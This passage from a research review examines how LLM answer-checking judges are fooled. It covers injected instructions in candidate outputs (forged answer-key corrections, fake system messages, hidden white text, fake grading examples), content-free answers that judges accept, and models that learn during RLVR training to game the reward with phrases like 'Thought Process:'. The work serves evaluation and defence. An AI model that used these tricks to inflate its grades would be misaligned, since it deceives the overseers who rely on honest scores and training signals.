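The comparison between the two scoring methods is also uneven. Under graded scoring, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as a success, so small random changes in score could produce many successes. Some increases may be deserved, since an answer that narrows the possibilities is closer to the reference than a wrong one. The gap between 0–9% and 13–49% therefore overstates how much safer yes-or-no scoring is.

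Average scores give a better comparison because they include the losses. Under yes-or-no scoring on GPQA-Diamond, vague answers scored lower than plain ones in 11 of 16 combinations of writer, judge and question type. Scores fell most on questions that needed a calculation, where a vague answer can easily leave out the number. Khatore and colleagues name Gemma 2 2B as the only exception, but their effect sizes also show small rises with Qwen3-4B as the judge.

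Under graded scoring, vague answers from GPT-4.1 mini scored lower in all eight combinations, while vague answers from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher in seven of eight. Partial credit may therefore reward hedging by a model that would otherwise often be wrong. A yes-or-no verdict removes most of that incentive, provided the criterion requires the judge to reject answers that name several conflicting possibilities.

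The tactics were also simple. The writers got the same instructions for every question and never saw a verdict, so they couldn't revise their answers in response. A writer that could try many versions and keep the ones that passed would probably do better.

### Why a colon can do better than a vague answer

The two sets of results are compatible, because the studies tested different answers on mostly different judges. Of Khatore and colleagues' four judges, only Qwen2.5-7B appears in the main results of Zhao and colleagues, where it was one of the harder judges to fool. Khatore and colleagues also used a different prompt, in which they called the judge a "strict grader" and told it that it did not need to assess correctness. This may have discouraged it from solving the question.

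The kind of answer may also matter. A judge can compare the claims in a vague or contradictory answer with the reference and reject the answer if they differ. If the answer is only a colon, it contains no claims, so a judge inclined to solve the question has only its own solution to compare with the reference. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that their strings worked less well when attached to a wrong solution than when they replaced it. Nobody has yet tested this directly by giving the same judges both kinds of answer under the same prompt.

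## Can instructions hidden in an output dictate the verdict?

Some judges follow instructions inside the answer they are judging. In a test of 16 judges that compared maths answers with a reference, the worst judge accepted fake system messages on 42% of the problems, and the best never accepted them. Most other studies measure scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In those studies, injected text raised the scores given by several models from 2025 and 2026.

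### Why a judge can take orders from a candidate

A language model judge receives the criterion, question, reference and candidate as one long text rather than as separate inputs. Labels such as "Response", or tags around the candidate, are part of that text too. Developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing guarantees that a model will only compare the candidate with the reference and not follow instructions inside it.

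Researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks that hide instructions in an output. A string-matching program is immune because the injected instruction would not match the reference, so the program would answer no. Unlike a content-free answer such as a colon, an injection contains an order to the judge or a false claim about the task.

Hidden instructions can come from a student or anyone else who wants a better score, but models can also produce them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) added rules against injection to its judge prompts because of patterns in preliminary experiments.

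People who check the same answers may not see an instruction hidden in them. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, put instructions into PDF files that contained one or two simple sums. GPT-4o normally judged "1 + 2 = 3" to be true, but it answered "false" when the file contained an instruction to do so, even in white text on a white page. None of the six models tested could read the white text in screenshots of two of the files. Giving the judge an image of the page instead of the file would therefore block invisible text, but not visible instructions.

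### What an injection can replace

In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) wrote five injections for automatic graders, each aimed at a different part of the task. The table describes each injection and the effect it would have on an equivalence judge that believed or obeyed it.

| Part replaced | What the injected text does | Effect on an equivalence judge |
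|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Claims that new marking rules give every answer full marks | Every candidate meets the criterion |
| Reference | Claims that the correct answer now includes any response | Every candidate matches the reference |
| Question | Substitutes a trivial question and answers it | Probably little, since the answer still differs from the reference |
| Verdict | Orders the grader to give full marks | The judge answers yes without comparing |
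| Judge's role | Casts the grader as a teacher who always gives full marks | The judge accepts wrong answers |

The most direct way for an output to attack an equivalence verdict is to redefine the reference, because the judge can then apply its criterion exactly as written and still be wrong. If the reference is 51, for example, a candidate might answer 47 and add that the answer key has been corrected to 47. The judge then has two statements of what the reference is, and only their positions in the prompt show which one comes from the answer key.

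The study's version was much cruder. The attacker had to use the same text on every question without seeing the reference, so the text claimed that any response was correct. A small correction to one answer is easier to believe, especially since real answer keys do contain mistakes. The study didn't test a correction like that. It also pooled the results of all five injections, so it gives no separate success rate for attacks on the reference.

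A judge's own beliefs might offer some protection against forged references. In the swapped-reference tests, GPT-4o rejected most candidates that matched a false reference, and it might do the same with a forged one. A judge that follows references faithfully, as most benchmarks require, lacks this protection and has to distinguish the genuine reference from the forgery.

### How far injections raise scores

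Li, Filippov and colleagues used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student responses to each. The grader received the question, the student's response, a reference answer and a marking guide. It graded every response five times with the injection and five times without. An attack succeeded if it raised the score by any amount.

Besides the five handwritten texts, the team tried two other methods. In one, a second model repeatedly rewrote an injection, using only the resulting scores as feedback. In the other, the attacker placed 32 invented grading examples before the response, all with full marks regardless of quality. Such examples can change the judge's criterion without an explicit instruction.

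The average success rate was 56.9%. The table gives the range across the four datasets for the handwritten texts, and the average rise in score as a share of the full scale.

| Grader | Responses with a higher score | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | +40% to +83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% to 91% | +20% to +76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% to 99% | +12% to +43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% to 92% | +11% to +34% |
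| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% to 9% | −7% to +2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the handwritten texts and gave significantly lower scores to the injected responses on one dataset. The invented examples worked much better, raising the scores of 20% to 72% of responses, depending on the dataset. A model can therefore ignore direct instructions and still pick up a false standard from examples.

The automatically rewritten injections did worse overall than the handwritten ones. Li, Filippov and colleagues suggest that a score alone gives the attacking model too little information about why an attempt failed.

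Like the graded scores for vague answers, these success rates count even small rises that might not change a yes-or-no verdict, so they can't serve as false positive rates for an equivalence judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the average rise was so large that many verdicts would probably have changed.

In a smaller test, reported in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) took 100 Estonian essays by ninth-grade students and added one sentence to the end of each, ordering the grader to give the highest score. GPT-4.1 then marked nine aspects of each essay from 0 to 3, using a prompt with no protection against injection.

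The sentence raised the total by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, about a quarter of the scale. Every essay gained at least two points and one gained 16, so random variation is unlikely to explain the increase. If 14 points were needed to pass, the average gain would change the result only for essays that had scored between about 8 and 13.

The Estonian graders had no reference answer, because an essay question has no single correct response. The test therefore shows that GPT-4.1 was influenced by instructions in the text it was grading, but not that such instructions would make it judge two different answers equivalent.

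### A grader that resisted

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, got a more reassuring result with Qwen2.5-72B. The model compared students' science answers with reference answers and sorted the students' answers into categories such as correct, contradictory and irrelevant. The researchers then replaced the students' answers with fixed strings, including orders to the grader, claims about the answer's quality and imitations of a scoring format. In every attack scenario, the model put more than 90% of the replacements in categories that earn no credit.

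The studies' designs help explain why this result differs from the Estonian one. Karjus and colleagues attached their sentence to a real essay that usually deserved some points, and the sentence could lead the grader to add a few more. Deng and colleagues removed the student's answer, so nothing could plausibly earn points. The studies also used different models.

Some failures had little to do with obeying hidden instructions. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes wrote a correct explanation from the reference and credited it to a student who had supplied almost nothing. It also sometimes treated a claim about the answer's quality as the student's own comment and gave partial credit.

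Ordinary edits caused more trouble. The researchers used software to paraphrase answers, replace words with synonyms, and add typing errors, scanning errors and unneeded words. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the model's agreement with the human labels the most.

This result is weak evidence that the model fails on true synonyms, because automatic replacement often picks a word that doesn't fit the context. Deng and colleagues examined two of the rejections counted as errors and found that such swaps could change the meaning or break the grammar, so some of the rejections may have been reasonable.

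### Injection in reference matching itself

The most direct evidence on equivalence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested maths verifiers on 13 kinds of bad answer. Three of these were injections that replaced the candidate's whole answer. One was an order to the judge, another imitated a system message, and the third imitated the end of a judge's report with a favourable verdict.

The table shows how often nine of the judges answered yes. Stray symbols contain no instruction, so their column helps distinguish following instructions from a general tendency to accept nonsense.

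| Judge | Stray symbols | Order to the judge | Fake system message | Fake verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 17.2% | 41.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 35.5% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 13.6% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 23.4% | 32.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
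| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted stray symbols more often than it accepted any of the injections, so its high acceptance rates don't show that it was following instructions. Qwen2.5-72B gives clearer evidence because it accepted fake system messages 10% of the time but almost never accepted symbols, which suggests that the content mattered. The 10% rate fits the finding by Deng and colleagues that the same model rejected more than 90% of their attack strings.

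Fake system messages succeeded more than 30% of the time on four judges (the three maths-specialised Qwen models and R1-Distill-Verifier) and less than 11% of the time on the other 12. Size alone did not protect a judge, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B was among the four.

The test may understate what a better-informed attacker could do. Most of the injected texts called for a verdict in words, although the prompts that Huang and colleagues print ask for a 1 or a 0. None of the three attacks involved redefining the reference. But a real attacker would often attach the injection to a wrong answer, and the judge might notice the mismatch.

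*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also studied correct-or-incorrect verdicts against a supplied solution, using seven open models. The attacker could alter the whole grading prompt, which gives far more control than writing only the candidate answer. Attacks that added role-play instructions or otherwise rewrote the prompt succeeded more often than attacks that added a computer-optimised string of tokens, but neither result shows what an attacker could achieve by writing only the candidate answer.

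One of their ideas does apply to equivalence judges. They looked for attacks that change chosen verdicts while leaving the judge's overall accuracy almost the same. If one of 51 systems in a benchmark injects instructions, the judge's average accuracy may barely move even though that system's score is worthless. Checking accuracy separately for each system would make such an attack easier to spot.

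### What is known about 2026 models

Direct evidence on the newest models comes from tasks other than judging equivalence. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested safety judges that included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that direct injections and self-justifying messages overturned at most 6% of any judge's decisions to block a harmful request. A safety judge is meant to detect hostile text, so an equivalence judge might be less likely to detect it.

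A personal test published by mpt.solutions is closer to equivalence judging because the grader marked quiz answers correct or incorrect, although it worked from a list of criteria. The test had only 12 hostile answers, two for each of six types of manipulation. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 12, with or without a warning in the prompt. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 11 without a warning and all 12 with one.

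Twelve answers are too few to show that an attack is rare. A judge that accepted 20% of such answers would still reject all 12 about 7% of the time. The answer that Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted described itself as meeting the grading criteria without answering the question, and it contained no instruction.

### Warnings and delimiters

The simplest defence is to mark the candidate output as data. The prompt puts it inside delimiters, such as tags, and tells the judge to ignore any instructions there. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested this defence and two other additions to the prompt, a list of common manipulations to ignore and a final reminder of the genuine marking guide, both separately and all together. They also tested screening, in which a separate model looks for injections before the judge sees the candidate output.

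The table shows how often the score still rose. The figures without a defence are averages over the four datasets.

| Grader | Handwritten, no defence | Handwritten, warning | Handwritten, screening | Invented examples, warning | Invented examples, screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
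| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

Warnings helped most graders but left several easy to manipulate. They barely protected Llama 3.1 8B from the handwritten texts. Even with a warning, the invented examples raised the scores of at least 40% of responses for every grader.

The warnings changed scores by less than 1% on average for outputs without hidden instructions. The study did not test equivalence judgments, but if the same held for verdicts scored as 0 or 1, fewer than one verdict in 100 would change, and only some of those changes would turn a correct match into a mismatch.

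The position of the warning may matter. In Qwen3-4B, delimiters and a warning placed before the response cut the model's attention to an injected instruction by 54.5%, while the two defences placed after the response cut it by 28% and 32%. Attention is only an indirect measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, so these results justify testing early warnings but don't prove that they change more verdicts.

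### Screening

Screening worked better than warnings in every comparison in the table. The best screening model, PIGuard, detected 94% of the handwritten injections and 78% of the invented examples. Another model, OSS-Guard, detected 96% of the handwritten injections but only 3% of the invented examples, so detecting familiar attacks is little evidence that a model will detect unfamiliar ones.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. PIGuard missed only about 6% of the handwritten injections sent to Gemini 3 Flash, and every response it caught was supposed to get its original score back, yet 22% of the scores reportedly rose.

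That assumption also makes screening look better than it would be in practice. A real grader would have to remove the injected text or pass the response to a person. If it rejected every flagged candidate, each false alarm on a correct answer would lose a match. The published accuracy and detection rates imply that PIGuard flagged about 0.3% of the honest responses in the handwritten tests. The loss could be greater among candidates that legitimately contain instructions, such as code or advice on writing prompts.

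### Extracting the answer first

Another defence is to show the judge only the part of the output it needs. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on AI agents, scores free-form results this way. A program extracts the relevant field, such as the body of an email, and a language model answers one yes-or-no question about it without seeing the rest of the agent's work. The benchmark's use of extraction doesn't show how many attacks on the judge it prevents.

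Extraction works best when the field has a narrow format, such as a number, because an injection then can't reach the judge. If the program accepts any text, the attacker can put the instruction in the field itself. Huang and colleagues placed their hostile texts there, so their success rates show how often such attacks can succeed when extraction doesn't restrict the format.

A program that extracts answers can miss correct ones or cut them short. For example, a program that looks for a number in a box will miss "one half" written in a sentence. For open-ended questions, the whole response may be the answer, so extraction leaves an attacker almost as much room to hide instructions.

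### Training, and its cost in correct matches

Training can make a judge both more accurate and more vulnerable. After Huang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, it missed an average of 9% of correct matches on four sets of maths answers, down from 24%. But it also accepted 32.5% of fake system messages, up from 1.7%, and 23.4% of orders, up from 10.0%.

The xVerify models accepted each kind of injection less than 1% of the time. This protection did not make them miss more correct matches on the same four sets, where the 3-billion-parameter model missed about 5%, compared with 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The miss rate can be much higher on other material, as it was on the expert-level maths answers described earlier.

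Rule-based checkers avoid injection because they don't use a language model. The Hugging Face checker missed about 7% of correct matches on the four maths sets. Huang and colleagues reduced this to 2% by sending the answers it rejected to the larger xVerify model. But a wrong answer with an injection attached would normally fail the rules and go to xVerify too, so the combination is only as resistant to injection as xVerify is.

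## What happens when a model is trained against the judge?

A judge's mistakes do the most harm in training when the model can learn to cause them. In a 2025 training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the model stopped answering questions and mostly wrote "Thought Process:", yet the judge still marked about 90% of its replies correct. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, which is why some studies conclude that training tolerates a poor judge.

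### The training loop

Training with an equivalence judge repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to a question that has a reference answer.
2. The judge compares each reply with the reference.
3. Each yes becomes a reward of 1 and each no a reward of 0.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

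Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version, GRPO, scores each reply against the other replies to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the judge accepts one reply out of four, that reply has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three each have −0.58. If it accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula uses only the judge's verdict, so a reply containing just a colon, if accepted, gets the same advantage as an accepted correct answer.

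### A run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four replies per question and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Training collapsed as the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the model's behaviour moved sharply away from its starting point, despite a small penalty for such movement.

The team then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. It replied "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%, and almost all the remaining replies were similar openers. Anyone who saw only the judge's 90% score would have thought the training had succeeded. Yet the same judge was correct 94.3% of the time on the ordinary right and wrong answers in VerifyBench.

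This was a single run, but Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure in *AdvJudge-Zero*. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed on the MATH questions, mostly settling into empty replies within about 170 steps. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error is as likely on one wrong reply as on any other, and the same holds among right replies. A systematic error depends on something in the question or reply, such as a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid some systematic errors, but not random ones.

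If the judge's errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR. The damage to training depends on the difference, 1 − FPR − FNR, which is also the factor that shrinks the gaps between benchmark scores. The language model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500 would give correct answers an average of 0.838 and wrong ones 0.336. The difference of 0.502 is about half the signal from a perfect judge. If the difference is zero, the model has nothing to learn from, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

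Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact only when training subtracts the average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the signal further.

The factor is calculated from fixed error rates, so it can't be used to predict an error that the model learns to trigger. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to accept "Thought process:" as a correct answer to every question. In 100 replies, the model gives 50 correct answers, 49 wrong answers and one reply that contains only that phrase. The judge accepts one of the 50 incorrect replies, so its false positive rate is 2% and the factor is 0.98.

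But the phrase earns a reward every time, while the model's other replies earn one only about half the time. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. If the model ends up writing nothing else, the false positive rate is 100% and the factor is zero.

### Planted flaws

Egashira and colleagues added flaws to an otherwise perfect answer checker to compare different errors under controlled conditions. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The table shows the results for each flaw.

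| Planted flaw | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower progress, mostly to a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common mathematical format | Slower progress, then a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
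| Accepts any reply containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Training could recover from even an extreme false negative rate when the model could learn to avoid the false negatives. The checker that rejected English answers began with a false negative rate near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

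The two keywords affected accuracy very differently because they encouraged different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model added the word to working that was mostly correct. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output, giving −33.0534 for the sum above instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the model trained with the perfect checker.

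Egashira and colleagues then tested various three-token phrases as triggers. Training tended to collapse when a phrase was initially common and appeared mostly in worse-than-average replies. Common phrases that appeared in better replies tended to stall progress. Rare phrases that appeared in bad replies usually disappeared before the model could exploit them. Openers such as "Thought process:" may be especially dangerous because models already write them often and only have to stop there to exploit a judge that accepts them.

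Accepting near misses is the flaw closest to a real equivalence criterion. The tolerances were 10% and 100%, far looser than the 1% that Chandak and colleagues allow. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every reply, so there was little pressure on the model to become more accurate.

When the team kept the tolerance on only one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule taught the model to overestimate or underestimate. A lower initial false positive rate therefore didn't mean the rule was safer to train against.

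### A more accurate verifier that failed

Huang and colleagues saw a model exploit flaws that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions, checking its replies with a rule-based checker and then using a small language model to judge only those the rules rejected. With the rules alone, the trained model averaged 55.0% on six maths tests. Adding an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second verifier raised the average to 57.3% and lengthened training by 25.7%.

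The researchers then trained that second verifier to judge answers better. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its yes verdicts were also right more often. But after about 450 steps of training a model with this verifier, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the model's answers fell steeply. The model had learned to reply with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Even the best version saved during the run averaged 55.6%.

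The team also trained a model using xVerify's 3-billion-parameter model as the judge, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. The judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the tests, rose steadily to 21.7%. These results support using this kind of verifier.

A model does not always learn to exploit a verifier that accepts nonsense in a fixed test. The ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted 23.6% of stray symbols in such a test, but the model trained against it never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that their model was too weak to find it, so a stronger model might.

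### Wrong answers that many questions share

A judge that accepts a colon as an answer to every question may be more dangerous than one that makes the same number of unrelated mistakes. Li, Pandey and Chen tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) with a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The checker accepted the right product and one wrong number for each question, and they varied how many questions shared the same wrong number while keeping the false positive rate fixed.

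Suppose the checker accepts 37 as the answer to 4 × 6. If it rejects 37 on the other 63 questions, training on those questions teaches the model not to write 37, even for 4 × 6. If it accepts 37 on every question, training does not discourage the model from writing it.

At the start, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong, averaged over the questions. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong number. When all 64 questions shared the same wrong number, the average after training was 16.0%, but results varied widely between runs and the median was 11%. At a higher learning rate, sharing clearly made the problem worse, and the proportion rose in all ten runs. The effect of sharing disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model.

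The same study compared two ways of repairing a checker that accepted one wrong answer shared across questions and another specific to each question. One repair made the checker reject the shared answer and the other made it reject all the question-specific ones, so each eliminated the same number of errors. Rejecting the shared answer led to higher true accuracy than rejecting the question-specific ones, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. The checker's reward stayed above 0.97 after either repair, so it would not have revealed the difference.

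Li and colleagues have not tested this on a real language model, and some of the gap appeared even when the questions could not influence one another. Still, the result suggests first repairing errors that recur across many questions.

### The case that training tolerates errors

Other researchers have found that models can learn from very unreliable rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Ang Lv and colleagues reversed an answer checker's rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. The factor in this experiment is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the theory predicts some learning. With half the rewards reversed, the factor is zero, and the model learned nothing.

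Tolerance for reward errors varies between models and set-ups. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, though an unusual training setting may have caused part of the drop.

Results from Qwen models also need careful interpretation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test questions. Lv's result is harder to dismiss this way, because his model stopped learning when the factor reached zero.

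These experiments reversed rewards regardless of what a reply said, so no phrase could reliably earn a reward. The results are therefore consistent with the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, where one phrase worked on most questions. Plesner and colleagues, whose paper argues that an imperfect verifier is good enough, tested both random errors and a real model verifier on programming tasks. Reversing the rewards for up to 15% of the questions lowered performance by less than two points. But with a 4-billion-parameter model as the verifier, progress stalled at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

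Wrong reference answers are systematic, but a model can't cause them by changing its reply. Zhu and Kang replaced references with wrong answers that the model had given. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered scores on five maths tests by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all were.

Rejecting correct answers also harms training, even if it rarely causes a collapse. In one maths study, a model scored 54.46% after training in which a small language model accepted correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and 51.82% after training with the checker alone.

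### Why a fixed test can overstate safety

Accuracy on a fixed test is still useful for ruling out bad judges. In training experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, accuracy is much less useful for predicting how well a judge will work in training. Using xVerify as the reward instead of Math-Verify improved results by only 0.8 points, although xVerify scores about 30 points higher on its developers' test set.

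Training also exposes the judge to far more replies than a typical test does. The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues used 256 replies at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in total. A string that appears once in 10,000 replies would appear about 13 times in such a run, but probably not at all in a test of 1,000 answers. If the judge accepts the string, training can make the model produce it often.

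The replies a judge assesses also change as the model improves. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, partly because stronger models solved harder questions, which had more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose rate of spotting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models it checked got stronger. Having a reference should make the task easier, so the drop may be smaller for equivalence judges.

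### Audits during training

More detailed training logs can't solve the problem by themselves. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the questions, replies and verdicts, and anything calculated from them, are not enough to determine whether the accepted replies are correct.

If a verifier gives the same verdicts in two cases, training produces the same records in both, even if all the accepted replies are correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. An automatic alarm based only on those records would therefore sound equally often in both cases.

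Warning signs can still help people who know something about the task. In the failed run, the sudden fall in reply length was a clue only because a person knows, independently of the verifier, that "Thought Process:" can't answer a question.

An audit checks whether a sample of the replies the judge accepted are correct. If 5% of the accepted replies are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong reply. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 63%, so repeated audits are better than a single one for catching a problem early.

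Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the auditor, giving it each saved model version's replies to 1,000 training questions. It agreed closely with human annotators on ordinary replies (kappa 0.93), and its verdicts showed the gap between reward and correctness growing. But GPT-4o also accepts some content-free answers, so a trick could fool both the judge and the auditor, and people should read some of the replies themselves.

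Moya and colleagues also use audit results to correct the training, so that the model becomes less likely to give wrong replies that the judge accepts and more likely to give correct ones. In their language model experiment, the reward rose while correctness fell, until this correction reversed the trend. The correction works only if it is strong enough to outweigh the rewards for wrong answers.

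Another option is to replace the flawed verifier with a reliable one at regular intervals. When Egashira and colleagues did this at every tenth step, models that had stalled mostly recovered. The same schedule only slowed the collapse caused by a harmful keyword, and they had to use a perfect verifier at every second step to prevent it. The models usually kept writing the keyword but combined it with correct answers. The flawed verifier then accepted every output and so provided no training signal, which left the models to learn from the perfect one.

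### Testing the verifier beforehand

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends attacking a verifier with generated wrong answers before training begins. In one test, a deliberately weak maths checker, which accepted a reply if the first number in it was correct, accepted 100 of 120 wrong replies. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero.

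The zero applies only to the generated replies, and Ray designed both the flaws and the repairs. Math-Verify, an existing checker, provides more useful evidence. It accepted 10 of 60 replies that Ray counted as wrong, all of which mentioned the correct number without presenting it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on the criterion, which a team can decide before training.

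Ray also showed how easily a search can find such flaws. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple program using only the careless maths checker's verdicts took at most two attempts to find a wrong reply that the checker accepted. The program chose from a prepared list and no language model took part, so the speed may not carry over to real training.

*AdvJudge-Zero* provides evidence about language model judges from training runs. The researchers searched for strings that fooled a judge, then trained the judge to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that this prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives across two question sets. But in a new search, the researchers found strings that the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.
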